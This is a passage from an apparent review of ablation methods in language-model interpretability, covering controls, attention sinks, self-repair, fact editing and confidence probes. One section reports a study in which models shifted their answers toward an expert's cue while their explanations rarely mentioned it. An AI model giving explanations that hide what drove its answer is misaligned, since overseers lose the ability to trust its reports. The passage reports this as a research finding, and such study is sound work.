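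Choosing a layer window raises the same selection problem as choosing heads. For one of their restoration results, Meng and colleagues used the best window for each prompt, which favours windows that score well by chance. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models new facts, then copied an entity's vector from one layer to another while the model answered two-step questions. When they chose the most effective layer, accuracy in Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 12% to 50% on biomedical facts. They acknowledge this selection by calling the result an "oracle upper bound".

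A comparison of positions should choose both windows on one set of prompts and measure the effects on another. For CounterFact, holding out whole relations would be better than holding out random prompts, because prompts about the same relation share much of their wording.

### Damage that isn't specific to the task

Huang's five heads clearly affected copying more than other heads did. Huang also zeroed them on the addition task to test whether they were specific to copying. The log-probability of the right sum fell by about 0.27, two-thirds of the drop for copying. The difference between the two drops was 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random sets of heads (p = 0.078).

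In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274, but the advantage over matched heads remained. So there is good evidence that the GPT-2 heads affect copying, but not that they affect copying specifically. Addition is also an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small can't do it, so a drop in addition probably reflects general damage more than lost arithmetic. In DistilGPT2, however, the difference was 0.492, with p = 0.001.

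For the subject position, a better comparison would keep the ablated token and change the question. In "The Space Needle is tall, and the Colosseum is in the city of", the answer doesn't depend on the Space Needle. If zeroing early MLPs at "Needle" lowers the probability of "Rome" here nearly as much as it lowers the probability of "Seattle" in the usual prompt, most of the effect on "Seattle" doesn't come from disrupting recall of facts about the Space Needle.

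### An unrelated token in the same layers

Zeroing ten MLPs may disturb the prediction at any token position. One control is to repeat the intervention in the same layers at a token that shouldn't matter, such as the second "the" in "The Space Needle is in the city of". The effect there can be well above zero. In *Too Late to Recall*, a random position gave almost half the recovery of the selected one. Dai and colleagues also tested generic perturbations, and report that copying the entity's vector helped substantially more.

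The number of tokens has to match too. Blocking the subject may cut off four tokens, while an intervention at the final position affects one. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) controlled for this in prompts with worked examples by letting the model attend to equal numbers of each type of token. Template words and common function words still helped more than content words or a random selection.

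The windows at both positions also need to be the same width. Paraselli and colleagues tried windows of one, three, five and eight MLP layers at the tokens of a pictured entity. The wider windows moved the models towards the passage's answer, but some of the narrower ones moved Gemma-3-12B slightly away from it. A five-layer result at one position and a single-layer result at another could therefore have opposite signs just because the windows differ in width.

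The first few layers may need separate treatment because GPT-2's first MLP matters on almost any task. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) left the first two, three or four layers intact in its ablations so that the results wouldn't just reflect damage to the early embeddings.

### Subjects at the start of the prompt

Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries in its vector are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2.

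Setting four of these entries to zero raised the model's perplexity from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing four ordinary entries did no harm, and neither did setting the four large ones to their average values. The model seems to use the large entries as constants that don't depend on the text. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token.

An early MLP creates these constant values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) places it in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B. If a one-token subject opens the prompt in a model without a start token, zeroing the early MLPs at the subject position would remove these values and ruin the prediction, even if those MLPs stored no facts. The result would look like very strong evidence that they did.

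Moving or removing the start token doesn't reliably solve this. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved Llama-2-7b's start token to the 16th place, the sink score of the first position barely changed (0.93 to 0.92). Peng and colleagues removed the start token and measured how often a head put more than 30% of its attention on the first position. The rate fell from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first ordinary word became the sink instead.

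It is safer to keep a fixed token at the start, place the subject later, and never intervene on the first position. Li and Janson exclude the start token from all their ablations because its vector is the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues' template begins with "Given", which also keeps the subject out of the first position.

Attention sinks might explain part of an earlier result. Choe and colleagues found that with one-token subjects, restoration effects also grew at the next token. If some of the prompts opened with the subject's name, that name would have been the sink in a model without a start token. Peng and colleagues describe the sink's vector as nearly empty of meaning, so such a model may have had to gather facts about the subject one token later. Sinks can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-3.2-1B has a start token and showed the same growth.

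The very large values can also occur at the final position. In one group of models, including Mistral-7B, they can appear at words with little meaning, such as "from" and "of". Many factual prompts end in "of", so it would be sensible to include some that end in other words.

### Word order and the length of the name

Testing both word orders helps separate what the modules at the subject position do from what information they can use. But reversing the order also changes which group of words contains the first token. Geva and colleagues attribute the relation's larger and more spread-out effect in relation-first prompts to its containing the first token, not to the relation itself.

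Starting the prompts with the same words avoids the confusion. For example, "Note that the Space Needle is in the city of" and "Note that the city that is home to the Space Needle is" differ in word order but start with the same token. They end in different words, so the final position still needs the check described above.

The definition of the relation tokens may also matter. *Paths Not Taken* marked the relation words by hand and found that blocking the relation and blocking the subject both did their damage in layers 10 to 20, whereas Geva and colleagues found two successive ranges. Its prompts also covered several languages, so the definition is only one possible reason for the difference.

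A model may need more layers to assemble names with more tokens, as it does for split words. If so, averaging over names of one to six tokens will spread the effect at the subject position over several layers, but not at the final position. The subject's peak may then look lower and broader than it is for any single length. Comparing names with the same number of tokens prevents this and also lets the experimenter swap subjects without moving the later words.

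### Masking attention while holding the MLPs fixed

Any intervention on attention at one position also changes what the later MLPs there receive, so an apparent attention effect may really come from the MLPs. Paraselli and colleagues separated the two in prompts where a passage contradicts a remembered fact about an entity. They compared three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter stores the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens.
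2. In the masked run, these tokens can't attend to the passage from the first layer up to a chosen layer. The model computes everything else afresh, including the MLP outputs.
3. In the frozen run, the same mask applies, but the experimenter replaces the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens with the stored clean ones.

If $M$ is the log-probability of the remembered answer minus that of the passage's answer, the total shift splits into two parts:

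$$M_{\text{masked}} - M_{\text{clean}} = \left(M_{\text{masked}} - M_{\text{frozen}}\right) + \left(M_{\text{frozen}} - M_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Only the first part passes through the MLPs at the entity's tokens. For entities named in text, freezing the MLP outputs removed most of the shift that masking caused. For images, masking had little effect, and freezing changed little.

Unlike the severing test, which freezes MLPs at their corrupted values, this control keeps their clean outputs, so they can't respond to the mask.

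The frozen run combines values that wouldn't normally occur together, since its MLP outputs come from a run in which the entity's tokens could attend to the passage. The split can also depend on the order of the steps. An experimenter could instead leave attention unmasked and insert the MLP outputs from the masked run. The two routes interact if this gives the MLPs a different share, and no single percentage would then describe the MLPs' contribution.

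The same control could help explain why zeroing early attention at the subject in Qwen removes many related words from the subject's vector. If holding the MLP outputs there at their clean values restored those words, attention would matter mainly because the MLPs depend on its output.

### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter zeroes MLP or attention outputs at each position, using windows of equal width, and measures how much the log-probability of "Seattle" falls. These numbers are invented:

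| | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Subject position | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Final position | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The interaction is the gap between the modules at the subject position minus the gap at the final position:

$$(2.0 - 0.3) - (0.4 - 1.6) = 1.7 + 1.2 = 2.9$$

If zeroing MLPs always did a fixed amount more damage than zeroing attention, and one position was more sensitive than the other by a fixed amount, the gap would be the same in both rows and the interaction would be zero. Based on the row and column averages, this additive account predicts a drop of 1.275 for MLPs at the subject position and 0.875 for attention at the final position. The invented values for these two cases are each 0.725 higher than predicted, and the other two are each 0.725 lower.

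An interaction of 2.9 therefore rules out the additive account if it is large compared with the variation between prompts. The experimenter can check this by computing the interaction for each prompt and resampling the prompts.

The direction of this interaction doesn't depend on the scale, because a different module has the larger effect at each position. When the same module has the larger effect at both positions, the direction can depend on the scale. For example, if ablating the MLP and attention modules caused drops of 2.0 and 1.0 at the subject position and 0.4 and 0.1 at the final position, the interaction would be +0.7. But the MLP effect would be twice the attention effect at the subject position and four times the attention effect at the final position, so comparing ratios would give the opposite direction.

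Only part of the 2.9 interaction is specific to the subject. The final position contributes 1.2 of it, and attention there has to matter in at least one layer of any model that uses the earlier words. If the same ablations at an unrelated token lowered the log-probability by 0.5 for MLPs and 0.2 for attention, comparing that token with the final position would give an interaction of 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5. That would leave only 1.4 specific to the subject.

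The interaction also doesn't show what the modules do. The MLPs could produce the drop of 2.0 whether they retrieve facts about the Space Needle or only recognise its name. Part of that drop may come from using zero as the replacement value, and later modules may compensate for one ablation more than for another.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Confirm which values the code changes, and at which token | The ablation removes a mixture of heads or hits the wrong word |
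| Use log-probability or logit difference as well as accuracy | Effects disappear at 0% or 100% |
| Count answers outside the pair being compared | General breakdown looks like a change of preference |
| Choose heads or windows on one set of prompts and test them on another | The largest of many noisy effects looks real |
| Compare with random components from the same layers | Any damage in those layers would have a similar effect |
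| Ablate the same token when the question is about something else | General damage looks like lost recall |
| Repeat at an unrelated token, with equal windows and numbers of tokens | Any token would give a similar result |
| Keep a fixed first token and leave it alone | Losing the sink's constants looks like losing facts |
| Test subject-first and relation-first wordings | A limit set by the causal mask looks like a property of the module |
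| Compare names with equal numbers of tokens | Differences in name length blur or shift the subject's peak |
| Hold MLP outputs at clean values while masking attention | An effect that passes through the MLPs counts as attention's own |
| Compute the module-by-position interaction | One module or position is simply more sensitive throughout |

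## How models compensate for an ablation

A module at the final position can add a lot to the score of "Seattle" and still seem unimportant when an experimenter zeroes it, because the outputs of later modules can change in ways that make up for much of the loss. This happens within a single run, without any change to the model's weights. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't using the module.

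### Direct and total effect

A module's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the answer's logit in the model's last step. To measure it, an experimenter removes the output and holds every other module's output at its normal value. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when the later modules are free to respond, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define *self-repair* as the gap between the two:

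$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose an attention module at "of" directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "Seattle", and zeroing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Self-repair is then −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so later components offset 70% of the lost direct effect.

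This 1.4 could arise in two ways. A later component might add 1.4 that it didn't add before the ablation. Or a later component might normally subtract 1.4 in response to the attention module's output, and stop when that output disappears. Rushing and Nanda call the second case *anti-erasure*. With anti-erasure, the two components together add only 0.6 in a normal run, so the direct effect of 2.0 overstates how much the attention module helps.

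### The Hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found both kinds of response in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. On 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they ablated one attention or MLP module at a time at the final position, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts. They then tracked the logit of the answer the model ranked highest without ablation.

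For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a module was smaller than its direct effect. If the ablation had also broken the modules that depend on it, the total effect should have been at least as large. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less than usual.

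In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention accounted for more of the response to early ablations. By layer 23, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

One earlier explanation for self-repair was that training with dropout leads a model to develop backups. But Chinchilla 7B self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

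### Single heads and the normalisation step

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside factual recall. They ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text (a million tokens for Pythia-1B) and measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where that head had its highest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families.

The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes later components made up for almost none of the ablation's effect, and in other cases the answer's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct the result on a single prompt.

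Part of the effect doesn't involve any later attention or MLP module. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the division makes everything that remains larger. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing else downstream

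$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a logit is 20, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than three quarters of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, it reduced the normalisation divisor on every token tested, while resample ablation did so on 91%.

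A few neurons account for much of the remaining self-repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP often compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved differ between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple explanation.

### Response to damage or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They had four instruction-tuned models judge whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually, on a scale $\lambda$ where 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict. For each later unit $r$,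 they measured how much it supported the correct verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

This straight line fitted 68 of the 81 units they tested. The slope $\gamma_r$ was negative for 52 of the 68, so those 52 units supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at −1, 0 and 1 also predicted the results at −0.5 and 0.5, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

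A backup that switched on only after enough damage would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units already counteract the signal in normal runs, and that an ablation removes the signal they were counteracting. This could also explain some of the variation between prompts, because setting a neuron to zero may weaken its signal on one prompt and reverse it on another, so the strength of the same ablation varies.

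This description fits the late MLPs in Chinchilla well, but it doesn't clearly rule out backups, because a unit that normally helps a little and helps more after an ablation would also have a negative slope. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response here. That doesn't necessarily contradict the 30%, since reversing a signal may not shorten the final vector as deleting it does.

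A result from Yan and Jia can be read in the same two ways. When they blocked the final position's attention to itself in list questions, the late MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, especially the one due next. Yan and Jia suggest that these MLPs act as a backup, because attention from the final position to itself normally promotes the answers from about layer 28 on. But the same change in the MLPs' output would also occur if some of their neurons normally lower the answers' logits in response to that attention, and do so less when it is blocked.

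Components also oppose each other in much earlier layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output partly reverses the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output could instead point in the same direction as the removed contribution, an effect that was strongest in early layers.

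Ablating a single early layer at "Needle" could therefore have little effect because the next layer replaces part of what was lost. Zeroing a window of MLPs would prevent some of this replacement. The pattern doesn't appear in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't affect the best-known results at the subject position.

### Redundancy without a response

An ablation can also have little effect when no later component changes what it does, because another module already carries the same information.

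An experimenter can distinguish redundancy from self-repair by comparing the later modules' outputs with and without the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

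When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the heads' response to the ablation did support the answer. But these heads were already contributing before the ablation, so the example involves some redundancy as well as compensation.

### Freezing, joint ablation and regression

Freezing all later components and the normalisation divisor at their values from the unablated run prevents compensation and leaves only the direct effect. This fails for a module that works through later ones, because their frozen outputs still include the ablated module's contribution. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing only the normalisation divisor as a milder option, but this leaves the other forms of self-repair in place.

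*Joint ablation* removes a module together with its possible substitutes. In GPT-2 small, ablating the main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. It is hard to know which components to combine. GPT-2 XL has 96 attention and MLP modules at each position, which makes 4,560 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

Gong and colleagues narrow the search for backup heads by starting from a known set of important components. They measure every other head's ablation effect twice, with the known set present and with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the backup heads, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant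 component when components are tested one at a time in the intact model.

The method seems less reliable elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four groups of heads, its ranking correlated only weakly with measured repair, averaging about 0.12. Ablating larger sets isn't always more informative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small did less damage than replacing only those of the 26 heads in the name-completion circuit.

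Component attribution via regression, or COAR, avoids choosing the sets by hand. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate many random subsets of components and record the model's output each time. They then fit a linear model that gives each component $i$ a score $w_i$:

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

Here $f(C')$ is the output after ablating the subset $C'$, and $b$ is a constant. Each score reflects what a component contributes when various others are missing, so it can include some of a backup component's effect. Shah and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. In one with 22,720 components, the method's predictions for new subsets had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one component at a time. They also report that the method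 works on GPT-2 and Phi-2.

COAR assumes that components' effects add up, but they don't when one component can replace another. In the earlier two-module example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 if either module works and 0.1 if neither does. If each module is missing from half of the runs, both get a score of 0.4. They would get the same score if the model needed both of them, so the scores don't show whether either module is enough or both are required. If each is missing from only 5% of runs, as in the image classifier, the scores for two modules that can replace each other fall to 0.04, because both are rarely missing at once.

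The published version of COAR also can't compare token positions, because Shah and colleagues set a component's weights to zero, which changes its output at every token. To compare "Needle" with "of", an experimenter would have to ablate random sets of module outputs at particular tokens instead.

### Comparing the subject and final positions

The formula for self-repair doesn't work at the subject position, because modules there have no direct effect on the answer's logit. Even at the final position, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, while ablating the last layers had only direct effects.

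Ablating early layers also leaves more layers that could compensate than ablating late ones. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing layers 0 to 9 at "Needle" leaves 38 later layers, while zeroing attention in layers 30 to 34 at "of" leaves only 13. Equal drops in the answer's logit therefore don't mean that the model relies equally on both sets of modules, since later modules may have made up for more of the early loss.

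But an early ablation also gives the damage more layers in which to spread, so the result can overstate the module's importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, which makes the region seem more necessary than it is.

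No fixed correction for depth can solve this. The 70% repair in Chinchilla comes from middle layers at the final position, and we have no reason to expect the same figure at "Needle". Comparisons between models have a similar problem. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name-copying head in GPT-2 increased as the model was fine-tuned on the task, so a smaller ablation effect after training might only mean more compensation.

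It is safer to compare modules in the same layers at the same position, once with later modules free to respond and once with them frozen. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair often leaves them at the top of the ranking. Ablation can therefore still identify important modules at each position, even when the sizes of their effects can't be compared between positions.

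## From importance to causal role

Suppose that zeroing the early MLPs at "Needle" makes "Seattle" much less probable, and that neither the controls nor compensation accounts for the effect. The answer then depends on those modules. They might identify which building the prompt names, retrieve facts about it, or supply something the later layers need for any text. Only the first would count as query parsing, but all three could produce the same drop in probability, so this ablation doesn't show which role the modules have.

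### Five strengths of claim

Huang, whose controls came up earlier, ranks the claims that researchers make about a component from weakest to strongest. Applied to an early MLP at "Needle", the ranking looks roughly like this:

| Claim | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The module's output varies with the subject |
| Decodability | A classifier or projection can recover facts about the building from the output |
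| Intervention effect | Changing the output changes the answer, by more than changing comparable modules does |
| Specific contribution | The effect is larger for questions about the Space Needle than for other questions |
| Mechanistic role | The module performs a stated operation, such as retrieving the building's attributes |

Huang claims only that intervening on the five copying heads in GPT-2 small has an effect, because the evidence that they matter specifically for copying was weak. Huang writes that determining what the heads compute would require further evidence, such as activation patching or tests of how the effect depends on the input.

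Most ablation results on factual recall also show only an intervention effect. The 88% fall in related words that Geva and colleagues measured supports a weaker claim, because it concerns what a projection could decode rather than the model's answer. Showing a specific contribution would require the control suggested earlier, in which the experimenter ablates "Needle" while the prompt asks about the Colosseum.

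A stronger claim about a component can hold even when the weaker ones don't. For example, zeroing the few very large entries in LLaMA2-7B's activations has a huge effect, but those entries seem to encode almost nothing about the text. The reverse also happens. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

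### Predictions that separate two roles

Hu and colleagues propose a rule for inferring a component's role from the effects of intervening on it. The researcher first states the operation that the component supposedly performs, then derives where and when an intervention's effects should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay about the same. They argue for this rule by analogy with neuroscience and don't test it on a model, but the rule is easy to apply to the Space Needle example.

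The table gives the predicted effect of zeroing a module at "Needle" under four hypotheses. The "Rome" column refers to a prompt that mentions the Space Needle and then asks which city the Colosseum is in.

| Supposed operation | "Seattle", when asked for the city | "1962", when asked for the opening year | Cities as a group, when asked for the city | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins "Space" and "Needle" into one building | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |
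| Retrieves many facts about the building | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Retrieves only its city | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Supplies something all text needs | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A study that measures only the "Seattle" column can't distinguish any of these. The third and fourth columns are worth measuring because Chughtai and colleagues found that the modules that respond to the relation seem to promote countries or sports as a group, whatever the subject is. Damage to the subject alone should leave this group-wide promotion intact.

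The rows for joining the name and retrieving facts are identical, so severing and zero ablation couldn't separate these two hypotheses. Single-token names can, because a module that only joins tokens shouldn't matter for them, while one that retrieves facts should matter as much as it does for longer names. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLPs still had the larger restoration effect for single-token names. This favours retrieval, or at least counts against the hypothesis that early MLPs only join tokens.

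Hu and colleagues also distinguish the roles of components from how those roles depend on each other. Their example is a motor-planning region that mice have in both halves of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Apparently, each half could hold the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers could not have learned this by silencing only one half.

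"First parse, then answer" is a causal claim that the later modules at "of" use what the earlier ones have computed. Finding one important module at each position doesn't test this claim. To test it, an experimenter would have to change the subject that the earlier modules pass on and check whether the later modules' outputs change to match.

### Importance that ignores the variable

Even a large, concentrated effect may have nothing to do with the information under study. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows this on a different problem, the explanations models give for their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. The study tests whether the computation behind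 the explanation still uses the expert's choice.

The study pairs each usual kind of evidence with a control that removes the identity of the variable (here, which option the expert named) and leaves the rest of the procedure as similar as possible:

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
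| Copying in an activation moves the output | Any foreign activation would move it | A donor activation that carries a different option |
| A direction in the activations encodes the option, and removing it changes the output | Removing any direction fitted this way would change it | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels |

In an early experiment on how Qwen3-1.7B produces its answer, the evidence for localisation weakened when Eftekharizadeh scored the cue's effect over the full sequence. Initially, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as matched random components did. With full-sequence scoring, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

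The copying experiment failed in a similar way. Copying in activations from the original prompt moved the explanation's readout by 0.194, while activations from a prompt in which the expert named a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting outside activations, regardless of which option the expert had named.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction predicted the difference between options with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and removing it had a small but statistically clear effect. Removing random directions with the same general geometry had less effect, so the result would have passed an ordinary control. But removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

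A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but its edits were about three times as large as those in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other. Eftekharizadeh describes the failures only as "not established", since the explanation might use the expert's choice through a route that these interventions missed. The paper also acknowledges that changing the expert's option changes whether the expert agrees with the answer being explained, so even a clean pass wouldn't isolate the effect of the option itself.

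Factual recall experiments should use at least two donor prompts. Copying in an activation from an Eiffel Tower prompt may make "Seattle" less likely by the same amount as copying one from a Colosseum prompt. But if the activation carries the subject, the first should make "Paris" more likely and the second should make "Rome" more likely.

### Whether edits work where tracing points

Editing a fact seems like a good independent test of where a model stores it. If a module stores the Space Needle's city, changing that module's weights should be the best way to change the city the model gives. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, and their edits worked. But they compared tracing and editing only on averages over many facts, so Hase and colleagues checked whether the two agree for individual facts.

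They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J could complete. For each fact, they restored five MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest tracing effect at any token for each layer. They then edited the fact with ROME, the method from Meng and colleagues' first paper, which changes the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false object. Their measure of success was

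$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o_{\text{false}}] - P[o_{\text{false}}]}{1 - P[o_{\text{false}}]}$$

A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the false object, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris.

The tracing effect, which is used to locate a fact, barely predicted how well an edit worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, its correlation with the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across layers, layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

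The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's poor scores. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The last layer's failure is expected from the model's architecture, since ROME chooses a new MLP output at the last subject token, and what the last layer adds there can't reach the final position. Scores at the remaining layers were so close to the maximum that there was little variation for tracing to predict.

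A ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though. Hase and colleagues also tested the edited facts on rephrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success. Most of the variance was left to explain, and adding the tracing results explained another 2.4 percentage points.

The result survived many other changes:

- Four editing methods, each applied to five tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening a correct one. Tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the explained variance in the rewrite score. It helped most when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noised subject, the task most like tracing itself.
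- The 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points.
- GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-J, and tracing effects from the last subject token only.
- Zero ablation of the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens instead of tracing. Its effects didn't predict edit success either.

On one reading, tracing shows where information about the answer is present during a run, which needn't be where the model stores it. A clean activation includes what earlier layers computed, so tracing could peak well after the weights that supplied the fact.

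The other reading is that edit success is a poor test of location. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model accumulates over five or ten other layers. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They admit this would be surprising, since reordering a transformer's layers usually damages it seriously, and they leave it as a hypothesis. They think tracing and editing answer different questions, and they don't conclude that tracing is invalid.

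The high scores favour the second reading. If ROME can write a false city into almost any layer, its success in a given layer is little evidence that the true city was stored there. This also removes the main independent evidence for tracing, so the high scores don't vindicate that method. The successful edits to Qwen's MLPs, mentioned earlier in connection with early attention, are weak evidence for the same reason.

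The conclusions drawn from tracing about token position are better supported than those about layers. ROME works better on average when it sets the new output at the last subject token than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues give tracing some credit for this, but note that this is also an average result and that comparing positions fact by fact would provide stronger evidence.

### A confidence signal that moves with accuracy

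An ablation that changes two outputs at once does not necessarily show that one circuit produces both. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) draw this inference, concluding that one circuit produces both a model's answers and its confidence in them. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, most of which test factual recall.

For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts this share from the last-layer vector at the end of the prompt. If a model gets a question right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47. They hypothesized that the components that produce the answer also produce this confidence signal.

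They zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time and compared the fall in accuracy with the change in the probe's output. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the two matched better than they did after the layers were randomly shuffled, though the match was loose (median $R^2$ of 0.33). When they ablated random sets of components, using the COAR method from the last section, the correlation was significant in all but one case.

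General damage to the model could produce much of this. Teplica and colleagues warn that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes stops the model from producing coherent language. Such a model will get questions wrong, and its last-layer vector will be unlike any in the probe's training data. Accuracy and the probe's output will both change, even if the layer had no particular role in either.

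The scoring method makes this harder to rule out. It uses the absolute change in the probe's output because severe damage can make the probe more confident while the model gets worse. This precaution is sensible, but it counts a rise in the probe's confidence as agreement with a drop in the model's accuracy.

However, in 27 of the 38 combinations, the probe's raw output after an ablation predicted the damaged model's accuracy better than chance. So the probe's output often fell roughly in line with the model's accuracy, which arbitrary damage wouldn't obviously cause.

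Their causal tracing experiment restores activations instead of deleting modules. They replaced the subject's embeddings with zeros in 100 CounterFact questions, restored clean activations, and used the recovery of the probe's output to predict the recovery of the answer's probability. The prediction worked well in most cases ($R^2$ above 0.6). For both outputs, the important locations were early layers at the subject's tokens and late layers at the final position.

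However, some of that overlap is guaranteed, because the probe uses the same final vector that the model uses to predict its answer, and both depend on information about the subject. Restoring a vector that identifies the subject will tend to help both, even if entirely different modules then compute the answer and the confidence.

Cases where the two outputs respond differently are more informative about roles. Information about confidence and about the answer often reached the final position through attention in different layers. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the answer "Google" below its level in the corrupted run. Teplica and colleagues suspect that a mechanism stops the model from copying words from the question. Neither simple damage nor a fully shared circuit explains such opposite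 changes very well.

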